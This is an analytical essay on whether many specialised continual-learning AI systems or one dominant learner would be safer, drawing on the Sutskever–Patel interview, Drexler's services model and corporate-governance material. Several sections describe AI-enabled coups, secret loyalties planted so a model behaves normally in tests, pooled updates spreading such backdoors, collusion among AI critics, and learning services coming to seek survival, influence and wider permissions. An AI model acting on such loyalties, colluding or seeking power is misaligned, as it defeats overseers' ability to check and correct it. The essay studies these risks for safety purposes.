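# The safety of many specialised learning AIs compared with one dominant learner

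## What the two outcomes are and how they could arise

Continual learning means that an AI system keeps learning from its work after release. People learn this way when, for example, a new lawyer or mechanic arrives with a general education and learns the job by doing it. Developers finish training and testing most AI systems before release, and customers get an improvement when the developer trains and releases another model.

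Some researchers expect advanced AI to learn on the job, but they disagree about the market that would follow. Different firms might have specialised learners, systems that have each learned one field, such as litigation or chip design, far better than their rivals. Or one firm might have a dominant learner, a system that learns every job and leads in all of them. The two outcomes carry different dangers, and how dangerous each would be depends on more than the number of learners.

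### Learning after release

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs are useful, and the adjusting stops when the developer releases the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

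Models therefore have to learn skills before release. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he had argued that large companies were slow to rebuild their work around language models because the models lacked basic abilities such as continual learning, not because management was stodgy.

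Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. When a network trains on new material, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. Mixing old material with the new reduces the forgetting but takes more computing. Another reason is that if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually erode its original training.

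Conventional models are also easier to test than continual learners. A test certifies one version of a system, meaning its state between two updates. A conventional model stays at one version until its developer replaces it, whereas a continual learner might reach a new version every day. At Davos, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that safety tests from before a system's latest learning may no longer be valid, Transformer reports.

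What a system learns in use can end up in stored notes and skills, in weights that serve one customer, or in weights that all customers share.

Stored notes are the most familiar case. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is consulting a separate database of earlier conversations, much like an attached file. A developer can store skills in the same way, as written instructions for a task. A model can take in only so much text at once, but that limit has risen. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about two million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 25 novels. Because the weights don't change, people can read, correct or delete what the system has picked up. Some researchers think little more is needed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that larger systems with such aids will become indistinguishable from human learners without any new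 learning algorithm.

A system can also learn by changing weights that only one customer uses. The common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a small set of weights to a base model and trains only those. A base model is the general model that a firm trains further to make specialised systems. Each added set is about the size of a short phone video, so a supplier can keep a separate one for every client. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA. Transformer compares the technique to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which will not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. LoRA works for modest adjustments but not for large changes.

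When a developer changes the weights that all its customers share, what the model learned in one office becomes available in every other. Developers now do this in large steps, by retraining, but several research groups are trying to make the weights update during use. Google's Titans design adds to a fixed core model a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Google's Nested Learning design gives a network fast layers, which change at once, and slow layers, which stay stable to prevent forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests measured retention, not whether the model could acquire new skills in real settings.

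In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Stephen Downes (2026) comments on a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a language model that adjusts its own weights. To do this, the model must work out which of 27 billion numbers to change. The researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models made better repairs. Repairing a fault that someone introduced deliberately is still some way from learning a job by doing it. A developer could also keep the changes in one customer's copy or pass them on to everyone, so the technique doesn't determine who benefits from the learning.

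Pooled learning means combining what separate copies of a system learn into one model that all copies then use. Copies can pool written notes very easily by sharing the text. Merging changes to their weights is harder because it can cause forgetting. What one copy learned in a tax office could overwrite what another learned in a hospital.

A study at Bosch gives some idea of what a firm gains by overcoming this. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of the company's maintenance data, covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production while older ones kept running, and the machines produced too much sensor data for the company to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods predicted maintenance needs better than the alternatives, including a separate model for each configuration, and cut cost-related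 indicators by more than 40 percent. Within one factory business, then, a learner that accumulated knowledge across configurations did better than a set of specialists. But the tasks were closely related, so the result is weak evidence about fields as different as surgery and contract law.

### The exchange between Sutskever and Patel

The clearest public argument about which outcome to expect is Patel's November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He first objected to the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any job a person can. He said a human is not an AGI by that standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He pictured a superintelligence at release as a brilliant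 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already can, and Sutskever agreed.

Patel then described a scenario in which copies of one model take jobs throughout the economy, each learns its own job, and the firm merges what they have learned. He argued that the firm would then own a single model able to do every job, which would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. Human workers cannot merge their minds in this way. Sutskever did not dispute the merging. He replied that very rapid growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds.

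Later in the interview, Patel asked why the gains should not all go to whichever company gets such a learner working first. Sutskever answered that so far, when one company has produced an advance, others have scrambled to produce something similar, and competition has pushed prices down. He expected competition among learning systems to work through specialisation, as it does in markets and in evolution. One company's AI would be quite a bit better at some complicated area of economic activity, another's at a different area, and a third's at litigation. He introduced all this as a description of "the good world", so he was partly describing what he hoped would happen.

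Patel asked whether human-like learning contradicted the idea of specialisation, since such a system could learn the neighbouring field as well. Sutskever agreed that it could, but said the company already in that field would have put a great deal of computing and experience into getting so good, and a rival would choose not to repeat that. Patel answered that this requires many companies to start at about the same time. If one company had the learner first, he said, putting a copy into every job seemed manageable. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that events would go otherwise. He gave no further reason except an old joke about the difference between theory and practice.

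Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). An investor had announced in August that the launch of its first model was imminent, as reported in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. The company has raised about $8 billion, and its computing power is to grow about tenfold under a partnership that NVIDIA (2026) announced in July.

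Sutskever's point about cost explains why a latecomer would stay out of a field that a rival already holds, but not why different firms would hold different fields to begin with. If accumulated learning is expensive to repeat, that expense would also keep rivals out of every field if one firm reached them all first. The outcome therefore depends largely on how long the first firm has the learner to itself.

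Patel's December essay, published about a week after the interview, gave a reason to expect a short lead. He expected progress on continual learning to be gradual, with one developer getting partial results and others catching up while the ability is still immature, though he accepted that a sudden, complete solution would settle the contest. He compared it to in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from the text it is given, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers were still improving years later. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

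Sutskever said in his interview with Patel that the release of a successful learner would show rivals that something different is possible, but not how it works. He expected them to then try to work out how it was done. He also thought it most likely that several very powerful AIs would appear at roughly the same time.

The faster a system learns, the shorter the lead it needs to become dominant. Patel observed that a new employee at Sutskever's company is probably productive within six months. A system that learned at the same pace, in thousands of occupations at once, could be established across much of the economy before a rival one year behind had anything to sell. The leading firm would need enough computing power to run all those copies, and customers willing to give them access. A bank might also refuse to let its competitors benefit from what a copy learned there.

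A short lead would result in several firms, but they might not specialise. Each might have a system that learns everything, and they might all compete in every field. Whether they settle into niches depends on how far learning in one field carries over to the next. Sutskever told Patel that present models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is less promising in the long run than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. If future learners keep that weakness, every field will require its own large investment, and niches look plausible. But Sutskever's company is working towards better generalisation, and a system that learns a great deal from little experience could more easily repeat what a rival's system had learned. His prediction about niches fits best with learners that are good enough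 to be worth hiring but slow enough that their experience is hard to reproduce. Some experience takes time however fast a system learns. Lawsuits and drug trials last for years, and a firm that has been through them would keep an advantage over a newcomer whose system learns faster.

### What "many" and "one" run together

Patel and Sutskever mostly discussed two outcomes, one in which many firms have narrow systems and one in which a single firm has a broad system. Each outcome combines four features of a market that can vary independently.

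The number of firms determines how many owners make decisions about training, prices and safety. Breadth is how many jobs a single system does well. Sutskever told Patel that a superintelligent AI could be narrow and still useful. One firm could sell a hundred narrow systems, or five firms could each sell a broad one. Suppliers also decide whether to pool what their copies learn. A supplier with copies in a thousand hospitals may merge their learning, or keep each hospital's separate because the customers insist on it or because merging makes the system worse.

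Separate companies with different customers may all have built their AIs on the same base model, in which case every one of those AIs would inherit any flaw in it. Base models from separate developers may also be more alike than they look, since Sutskever attributes the strong resemblance among today's models to training on the same data.

| Market | Firms | Breadth of each system | Pooled learning | Base model |
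|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised learners with separate origins | Many | One field | Within each firm | Different for each firm |
| Specialised learners with a common origin | Many | One field | Within each firm | One, from a common supplier |
| Rival general learners | A few | Every job | Within each firm | Different for each firm |
| One firm with many separate specialists | One | One field | None across fields | Usually one |
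| Dominant learner | One | Every job | Across all jobs | One |

Intuitions about "many" and "one" go wrong in the mixed cases. If fifty firms build on one base model, customers can choose among fifty sellers, but a hidden fault in the base model can reach all fifty products, and the model's supplier can raise the price or withdraw access. If a single firm keeps its specialists separate, one board controls them all, but a bad lesson learned by the accounting system doesn't spread to the others. Rival general learners are each similar to the dominant learner in what they can do, but they have several owners, as the specialists do. These owners may compete harder than the specialists' owners would, because none of them has a field to itself.

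Four dangers vary across these cases. The first is concentration of power, in which whoever controls the systems an economy depends on can dictate terms to everyone else, including governments. The second is competitive pressure on safety, which arises in a race, where each developer gains by being faster but being faster reduces safety. The third is correlated failure, in which several systems fail together more often than chance would produce, so a backup can fail when people need it. The fourth is that AI systems may exceed oversight capacity, which is the staff, skill, access and legal power that outsiders have to check and stop them.

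## Arguments about power in the hands of one firm

A dominant learner could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its makers intended, because very few people would control it. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If AI carries out the orders instead, leaders lose one of the main limits on their power.

### How a small group could seize power

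Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They ask how a small group could use AI to take illegitimate control of a country. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, military officers, or a head of state who wants to escape the limits of the office.

The argument is that anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey, officials to process orders and technicians to keep the power on. Some will refuse, leak the plan or stay at home, and the fear of this probably prevents many attempts. Once AI systems can do the same jobs, a leader can replace these people. The replacement has to be extensive to matter, because AI that drafts decrees but can't hold a building still leaves the leader dependent on soldiers. The risk therefore depends a lot on how far armies and police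 forces automate.

A president could seize power using AI from several suppliers, for example by buying military systems from one company and administrative systems from another. But each company could build in limits or cut off the service, so the president would need all of them to go along. With a dominant learner, the president would need only one company to agree, and plotters who ran that company would not need anyone else's consent.

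Pooled learning would speed up the replacement of staff by AI. Much of the knowledge that keeps a ministry or a regiment running is unwritten, and only its staff have it. A system that worked beside them for a year could learn it and share it with its other copies. The staff would then lose the leverage of being hard to replace.

Developers already train models to put some people's instructions ahead of others', so they could train a system to obey one leader personally, even when an order is illegal. If the leader does this openly, other people can object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider secret loyalties, where a system would behave normally in tests and at work, and act for the person it secretly serves only when an opportunity came. A few insiders at the developer could plant such a loyalty, and AI systems that help build their successors could pass it on.

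The head of an institution can demand open loyalty from whichever AI systems the institution uses, however many firms supply them. The number of independent developers matters more for secret loyalty. If an army buys from four developers, plotters inside one of them control only part of its equipment. That may still be enough for a coup, since some have succeeded with a few units while the rest of the army stood aside. If all four developers build on the same base model, a loyalty hidden in that model could reach the whole army.

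With pooled learning, a loyalty that someone plants in the shared model reaches every copy at the next update. An auditor who has cleared one version would have to search again after each merge. Merging might also help the defenders, because later learning might overwrite a planted loyalty, and if someone discovers it, one correction can reach every copy. However, the firm would have to make that correction, and its leaders might have planted the loyalty themselves.

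Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, for example if a company kept its strongest version for internal use and sold a restricted one. They could use these systems to plan a takeover, break into computer networks or design weapons. This step depends more than the others on one firm being far ahead, because when rivals have comparable systems, defenders can use those to detect and block an attack.

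Specialised learners only partly reduce the danger of one firm holding too much power. If only one firm's AI had mastered cyberattack, that firm would have a very dangerous capability even if other firms led in law and medicine, although it would lack much of what a takeover requires. A government could also demand exclusive access to several firms' systems and combine them. A dominant learner already combines these capabilities, because it pools what all its copies learn. The army, the central bank and the newspapers each see only the copies that work for them, while the firm holds a model that has learned from all three.

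A firm also needs chips, electricity and buildings, and a government can seize buildings. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). A state could therefore cut off a rebellious AI firm fairly easily, at least until the firm's systems ran the chip factories and the state's own offices. This makes a coup by a company alone less likely than one by a company working with part of a government.

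### Control of income, information and supplies

A firm whose system did every job could gain a great deal of power without breaking any law. Money that employers now pay in wages would go to the firm as fees. Governments that tax wages would come to depend on taxing the firm instead, or on its goodwill. The firm would also handle its customers' letters, accounts and plans. A manufacturer that lost access to the system would suddenly have nothing to do its design, accounting and legal work, and fewer and fewer trained people would be available to take over.

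The present AI industry already has a milder form of this dependence. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) describes how large technology companies gain influence over AI developers without buying them. Since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight such deals and placed nearly all of them outside merger law. The British authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, exclusively supplied its computing and held an exclusive licence to its intellectual property. The authority nevertheless decided that this fell short of control. Microsoft later disclosed a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI.

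Vaithyanathan points out that a supplier of computing can learn about a competing developer's plans from the developer's bills and usage patterns. The owner of a dominant learner would learn far more, because the learner would do customers' work as well as supply the computing for it. The owner could then use a customer's methods to enter that customer's business.

Merger law covers deals that give one company control over another. A dominant learner could gain the same influence through ordinary sales contracts, and authorities would have no acquisition to review. They would have to rely on rules about conduct, which they usually apply after other companies have come to depend on the firm. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp's business interface for rival AI assistants, after finding that Meta's fees amounted to a ban. Authorities can therefore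 force a powerful firm to deal with others, but in the WhatsApp case rivals were ready to use the access, and the Commission did not depend on Meta for the Commission's own work.

These cases are good evidence that one company can depend heavily on another without any change of ownership. They're weaker evidence about a firm that supplies everything, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google still compete for developers' business. Specialised learners would fall somewhere between competing suppliers and a single supplier of everything. The firm that had mastered litigation could charge its clients a great deal, but it would need the accounting and chip design firms, and each could retaliate against the others. People might still gradually lose influence in such an economy, even if nobody seized power.

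### The case for a single developer

Some writers think the greater danger comes from having several powers that cannot restrain one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify. Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve problems, such as arms races, that persist because nobody can make separate powers cooperate. He also accepted that if a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilisation does too.

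A firm with a dominant learner is not a singleton as long as governments can tax it, regulate it or take it over, though it might become one or turn its home government into one. Until then, Bostrom's argument applies to it only in part, because states could keep competing over the firm after its commercial rivals had disappeared.

The claim that one developer would be safer rests partly on the idea that it would not have to race competitors. Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs, which is why he considered having his company work in private until it had a superintelligence ready. A firm with no close rival could also delay a release for a year of testing without losing its customers.

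However, the firm would have that freedom only after it had won. If developers believe that the first to build a general learner will take the whole economy, they have more reason to rush than if each expects to keep a niche. The argument is therefore stronger for a single project that governments and companies agree to set up than for a monopoly that emerges from competition.

The risk of theft is another reason to have only one developer. Suppose thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing each developer's model over some period, and these chances are independent. If five rivals each have a general learner, the chance that thieves get at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and any one of those learners can do every job. With a single developer whose security is the same, the chance is 10 percent.

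If five specialised learners each had an independent 10 percent chance of being stolen, thieves would get at least one of them 41 percent of the time, but they would usually get a system that has mastered only one field. The chance of losing any particular field, such as the design of viruses, is 10 percent whether one specialist holds it or one dominant learner holds everything. Concentration would help only if it also improved security. One developer could spend on a single site what five would have spread over several, but every foreign intelligence service would target that site, and thieves who succeeded would get everything the dominant learner's copies had learned.

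Belfield proposes a single project that the United States would lead with its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Participants would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or individual states. When he wrote, no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A developer at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

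Belfield proposes that the joint project be subject to national regulation and to an international agency, which would inspect AI developers much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under the proposal, states without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

Belfield's plan assumes that progress will keep coming from ever larger training runs. He estimates that by 2030 the largest could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Governments could find and guard a data centre of that size. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could spread training over many places or make it far more efficient. Continual learning would also weaken the plan. A system that learns at work acquires much of its ability in hospitals, offices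 and factories, so a guarded training site would contain only part of what makes it powerful.

A joint project would also have trouble earning the legitimacy that Belfield hopes for. An alliance may represent more people than a company, but most of the world's population would live outside it and have no vote on its decisions. The project would put the best AI and an army under the same political leaders, which is close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Allies could prevent this only if they had real power over the system, for example if running or retraining it required the approval of several governments.

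Another objection is that a single developer would give the world one set of values, including its mistakes. Sutskever suggested to Patel that companies should build AI that cares about all sentient life. Patel replied that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so this goal might not keep people in charge. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also said that if a powerful enough system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal, "we might not like the results". If several firms made different choices, people could compare them and abandon the worse ones. With only one firm, no outsider would have a system good enough to show what was wrong with the firm's system or to resist it.

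Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. His account of engineering safety supports this objection, because outsiders can only do the same for a dominant learner if the firm lets them inspect it and acts on what they find.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether other systems could contain a bad one. Sutskever thought things could go well for quite some time if the first several very powerful systems all cared about people. On that view, each additional developer adds another chance of serious failure, which favours having only one. But if well-behaved systems could detect and restrain a badly behaved one, having several developers would protect against an error that a single developer might make. Nobody has yet built the kind of systems he meant, so there is no direct evidence for either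 assumption.

### Anthropic's control structure as a test

If one firm owned a dominant learner, the firm's internal rules would determine who could direct it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has unusually elaborate rules of this kind. It has strong rivals, so it is not in that position, but it designed the rules partly to restrain itself as its technology became more powerful.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public harmed by a decision cannot.

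Control depends on five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, one share | 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
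| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust has the most important formal power, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, designed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four current trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

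The trust can lose its board majority through an ordinary vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), written under the pseudonym loops, describes the board shortly before the filing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was empty. Its appointees therefore made up three of the six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could recover its majority by filling the seat, but until then a united management side could have outvoted its directors.

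The founders control most other questions that go to stockholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake. They would then own about 2 percent of the company but still cast 50.1 percent of the general vote. Anthropic warns in its filing that public stockholders generally won't be able to affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

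The arrangement limits each founder's power. The founders decide the Class F vote only if a majority of them agree, which at first means at least four of the seven. Otherwise it follows the public's votes. If only three founders remain, two might be able to decide the vote. The Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, after which Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic.

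The power to amend these rules matters as much as the rules. When Anthropic set up the trust, lawyers who had worked on it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change it, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Their account includes Anthropic's description of the trust as a kind of "modest experiment". Stockholders would not need the trustees' consent to change the trust, as Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

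loops found no such override in the company's charter before the share sale. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of stockholders. The author concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch". Under the new structure, in Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

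Anthropic has a good reason to allow this. If nobody could overrule the trustees, foolish or corrupt ones could do lasting damage, especially since trustees choose their own successors. But the people who can remove the restraint are also those most likely to object to it. Investors would lose money if the trust's directors refused a profitable release, and the founders might disagree with the refusal. OpenAI's structure gives an outside body more of a role, because it rests partly on an agreement the company made with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure lowered the company's stock market value, but they could refuse.

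If the founders do need employees' votes to overrule the trust, the staff are an important safeguard, because many of them joined out of concern for safety and could refuse. But a firm with a dominant learner could do most of its work with AI and keep very few employees, and those who remained might be the ones closest to management. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the automation of labour in armies and ministries. The same automation could weaken the checks in the company's constitution even if its text stayed the same.

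Voting rules also do not constrain the people who can train and instruct the system. A small group with that access could act before the board met, or train the system to have a loyalty that the directors knew nothing about. The directors might even judge the learner by reports it had prepared itself. To stop such a group, the firm would need technical controls, such as a requirement that several people approve any change to the shared model, and outsiders able to confirm that the firm follows those controls. Anthropic's structure could plausibly stop a chief executive from taking the company in a direction that most of its directors oppose. It offers much less protection against insiders who conceal what they are doing, or against a decision that founders, staff and investors support but the rest of the world does not.

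### A cap on the strongest systems

If rules about who commands a system are unreliable, another option is to limit how powerful the system can become. Sutskever told Patel that it would be "really materially helpful" if the most powerful superintelligence had some kind of cap, but said he was "not sure" how to do it. He later mentioned restraints on the systems or some kind of agreement, without describing either.

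The first difficulty is deciding what to cap. Sutskever associated extreme power with a computing cluster the size of a continent, which suggests a limit on computing. The inspections and chip controls in Belfield's proposal could help enforce such a limit, since advanced chips come from few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. But two learners with the same number of chips could differ enormously in power if one had worked in every ministry and bank and the other had not. A chip limit would reduce the number and speed of the copies, but it would not remove what they had already learned.

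Governments could instead limit pooling, for example by requiring a firm to keep separate what its systems learn in defence, finance and the media. This would address the danger more directly. It would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but would have to examine the training process to find out whether a firm had merged its models. The firm would also lose some of the benefit of pooling.

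Sutskever also pointed to internal division as a restraint. People pursue one reward, tire of it and turn to another, and he described government as a "never-ending fight between three parts". A developer might try to build a less single-minded system, or divide authority over it among bodies with different interests. That would limit how the firm could use its power, but not how much it had, and the division would last only as long as no one could take over all the parts.

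Governments and companies would also have to accept any cap. Sutskever expected countries with friendlier rules for AI to grow faster, so each would be tempted to set its limit a little higher than its neighbours'. Companies have a similar problem. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company but thinks broader measures to slow development are useful only if the whole industry adopts them. Several developers of similar strength could each accept a limit if the others accepted the same one. But a firm that was far ahead would have no equal to bargain with and the most to lose, and the government that had to impose the cap might already depend on the firm's system.

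## Arguments about control among many specialised systems

When different people and organisations run many AI systems, no single board controls everything, but nobody is in charge of the whole either. Some researchers think such systems would keep one another in check and leave people in control. Others think people could gradually lose control even if every system did what its owner wanted.

### Whether one project would pull ahead

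In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether there would be many advanced systems at all. Yudkowsky expected an AI to become good enough at AI design to improve itself. Each improvement would help it find the next, so one project could go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, before any rival could respond. Part of his evidence was that the human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and similar in structure, yet only humans build cities. He concluded that a modest change in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

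Hanson looked to economic history instead. Farming and industry each made growth much faster, but no village or company took over the world by being first, because others traded with the pioneers and copied them. He thought a capable mind depends mostly on a large stock of knowledge that many people gather in small pieces, and much less on a few deep insights into design. If so, a project that kept to itself would lose to projects that exchanged parts and knowledge. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs of different designs could easily use each other's knowledge.

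Pooled learning complicates Hanson's argument. Copies of a dominant learner would constantly exchange knowledge without rivals ever seeing the exchange. This could give one firm the advantages that Hanson expected many firms to get from trading with each other. Rivals could still hire its staff, study its products and rediscover its methods. But even if Hanson was right about where ability comes from, one firm might pull ahead if its copies learned faster than its knowledge leaked to rivals.

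### Bounded services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that many advanced systems could take the form of a large collection of services, such as translating texts, designing aircraft and proving theorems. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Developing new services would also be a service, so the collection could grow until it did everything a general AI could do, without containing any single system that pursued its own goals.

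Drexler's case for safety starts from the claim that a system with a short, limited task has little to gain by misbehaving. Bostrom had argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Drexler pointed out that this applies only to goals that concern the future. A system that translates one sentence and then stops gains nothing from survival or power. Training it to be efficient should also remove any effort it spends outside its task.

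Bounded tasks should be easier to check as well. A developer can test each component separately, limit the information it receives and decide what it may remember. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for using thousands of specialised models. A specialist receives fewer kinds of input, its answers are easier to mark right or wrong, and experts in its field can judge its work. Repairing a specialist doesn't affect other fields, whereas correcting a general model often makes it worse at something else. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, which builds software for choosing among models, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

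One objection is that people will join services into agents, which plan and act towards a goal over time. A company could connect a planner, a programmer, a negotiator and a payment service, and tell the combination to make money. The combination would then have an open-ended goal even though each part was bounded. Drexler recognised this danger and imagined a system with internet access and the aim of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. He saw no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

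Another objection is that buyers prefer general systems. Drexler thought there was little practical demand for self-directed agents, because customers want translations and designs. But someone who wants to get rich has an obvious use for a system that finds ways to earn money without supervision. Quirke and colleagues concede that users tend to choose a single interface that does everything, so it is hard to sell even excellent specialised models. They propose a router, a program that passes each question to the most suitable model. This would give users a single interface, but whoever owned the router would decide which specialised models were used.

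Services have also come to share more technology than Drexler's report suggested. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, reads the report as describing firms that train a new model from scratch for each task. It objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, the general models on which many products are built. Drexler's later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, applies the services idea to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But a service built on a general base model has abilities far beyond its task. Further training, instructions and permissions limit what it does, and people can change all three.

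### When a bounded service keeps learning

Drexler relied on keeping learning separate from work, with each release a fixed piece of software, but he still allowed for learning from use. His example was self-driving cars, which send their experience to a central developer. The developer trains an improved version on the pooled experience, tests it and sends it to every car. A thousand cars collect as much experience in a day as one car would in almost three years.

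A service that changed while in use would skip that test. Suppose a litigation service starts by drafting briefs and learns from the outcomes of its cases. It may discover that results depend on which judge hears the case, when the client settles and what newspapers write. Each discovery gives it a reason to act slightly outside its original task, although nobody has decided to widen that task. Its time horizon could also grow. If the developer rewards it for a client's success over several years, staying in operation and gaining influence become useful to it, and Bostrom's argument applies again.

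A firm could limit the system from outside, for example with a fixed budget, a short list of permitted actions and a deadline. These limits hold whatever the system has learned, but a more skilful system can do more with the same permissions, including persuading people to extend them. Alternatively, the firm could keep Drexler's arrangement, test what the copies learn and release it in batches. If each test takes a month, though, the system on sale will always be a month behind what the copies have learned, and a less careful rival could offer a more up-to-date one.

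Drexler's arithmetic also implies an advantage for the firm with the most copies, because that firm gathers experience fastest. He used the arithmetic to show why developers would train centrally, but it also means that the leading firm in each field has reason to expect its lead to grow. If learning carries over between fields, the same advantage could produce a dominant learner.

### What systems need in order to check one another

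If there are many capable AIs, people may not have to trust any one of them. Drexler suggested asking several systems to propose answers and others to criticise them. A deceptive answer would survive only if every critic failed to expose it.

Drexler answered the common objection that very capable systems would conspire by listing conditions that make collusion harder. Collusion is harder among many different systems that make single decisions, rather than dealing with each other repeatedly, and cannot see each other's actions. It is harder still if one refusal ruins the plan. A designer can create these conditions by giving critics opposing aims, erasing their memory between problems and telling each only what it needs to know.

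The critics must also make different mistakes. Quirke and colleagues cite a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet that a group of independent judges, each right more often than not, becomes more reliable as it grows. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80 percent of the time when they all make the same mistakes. How similar real models' mistakes are has to be measured.

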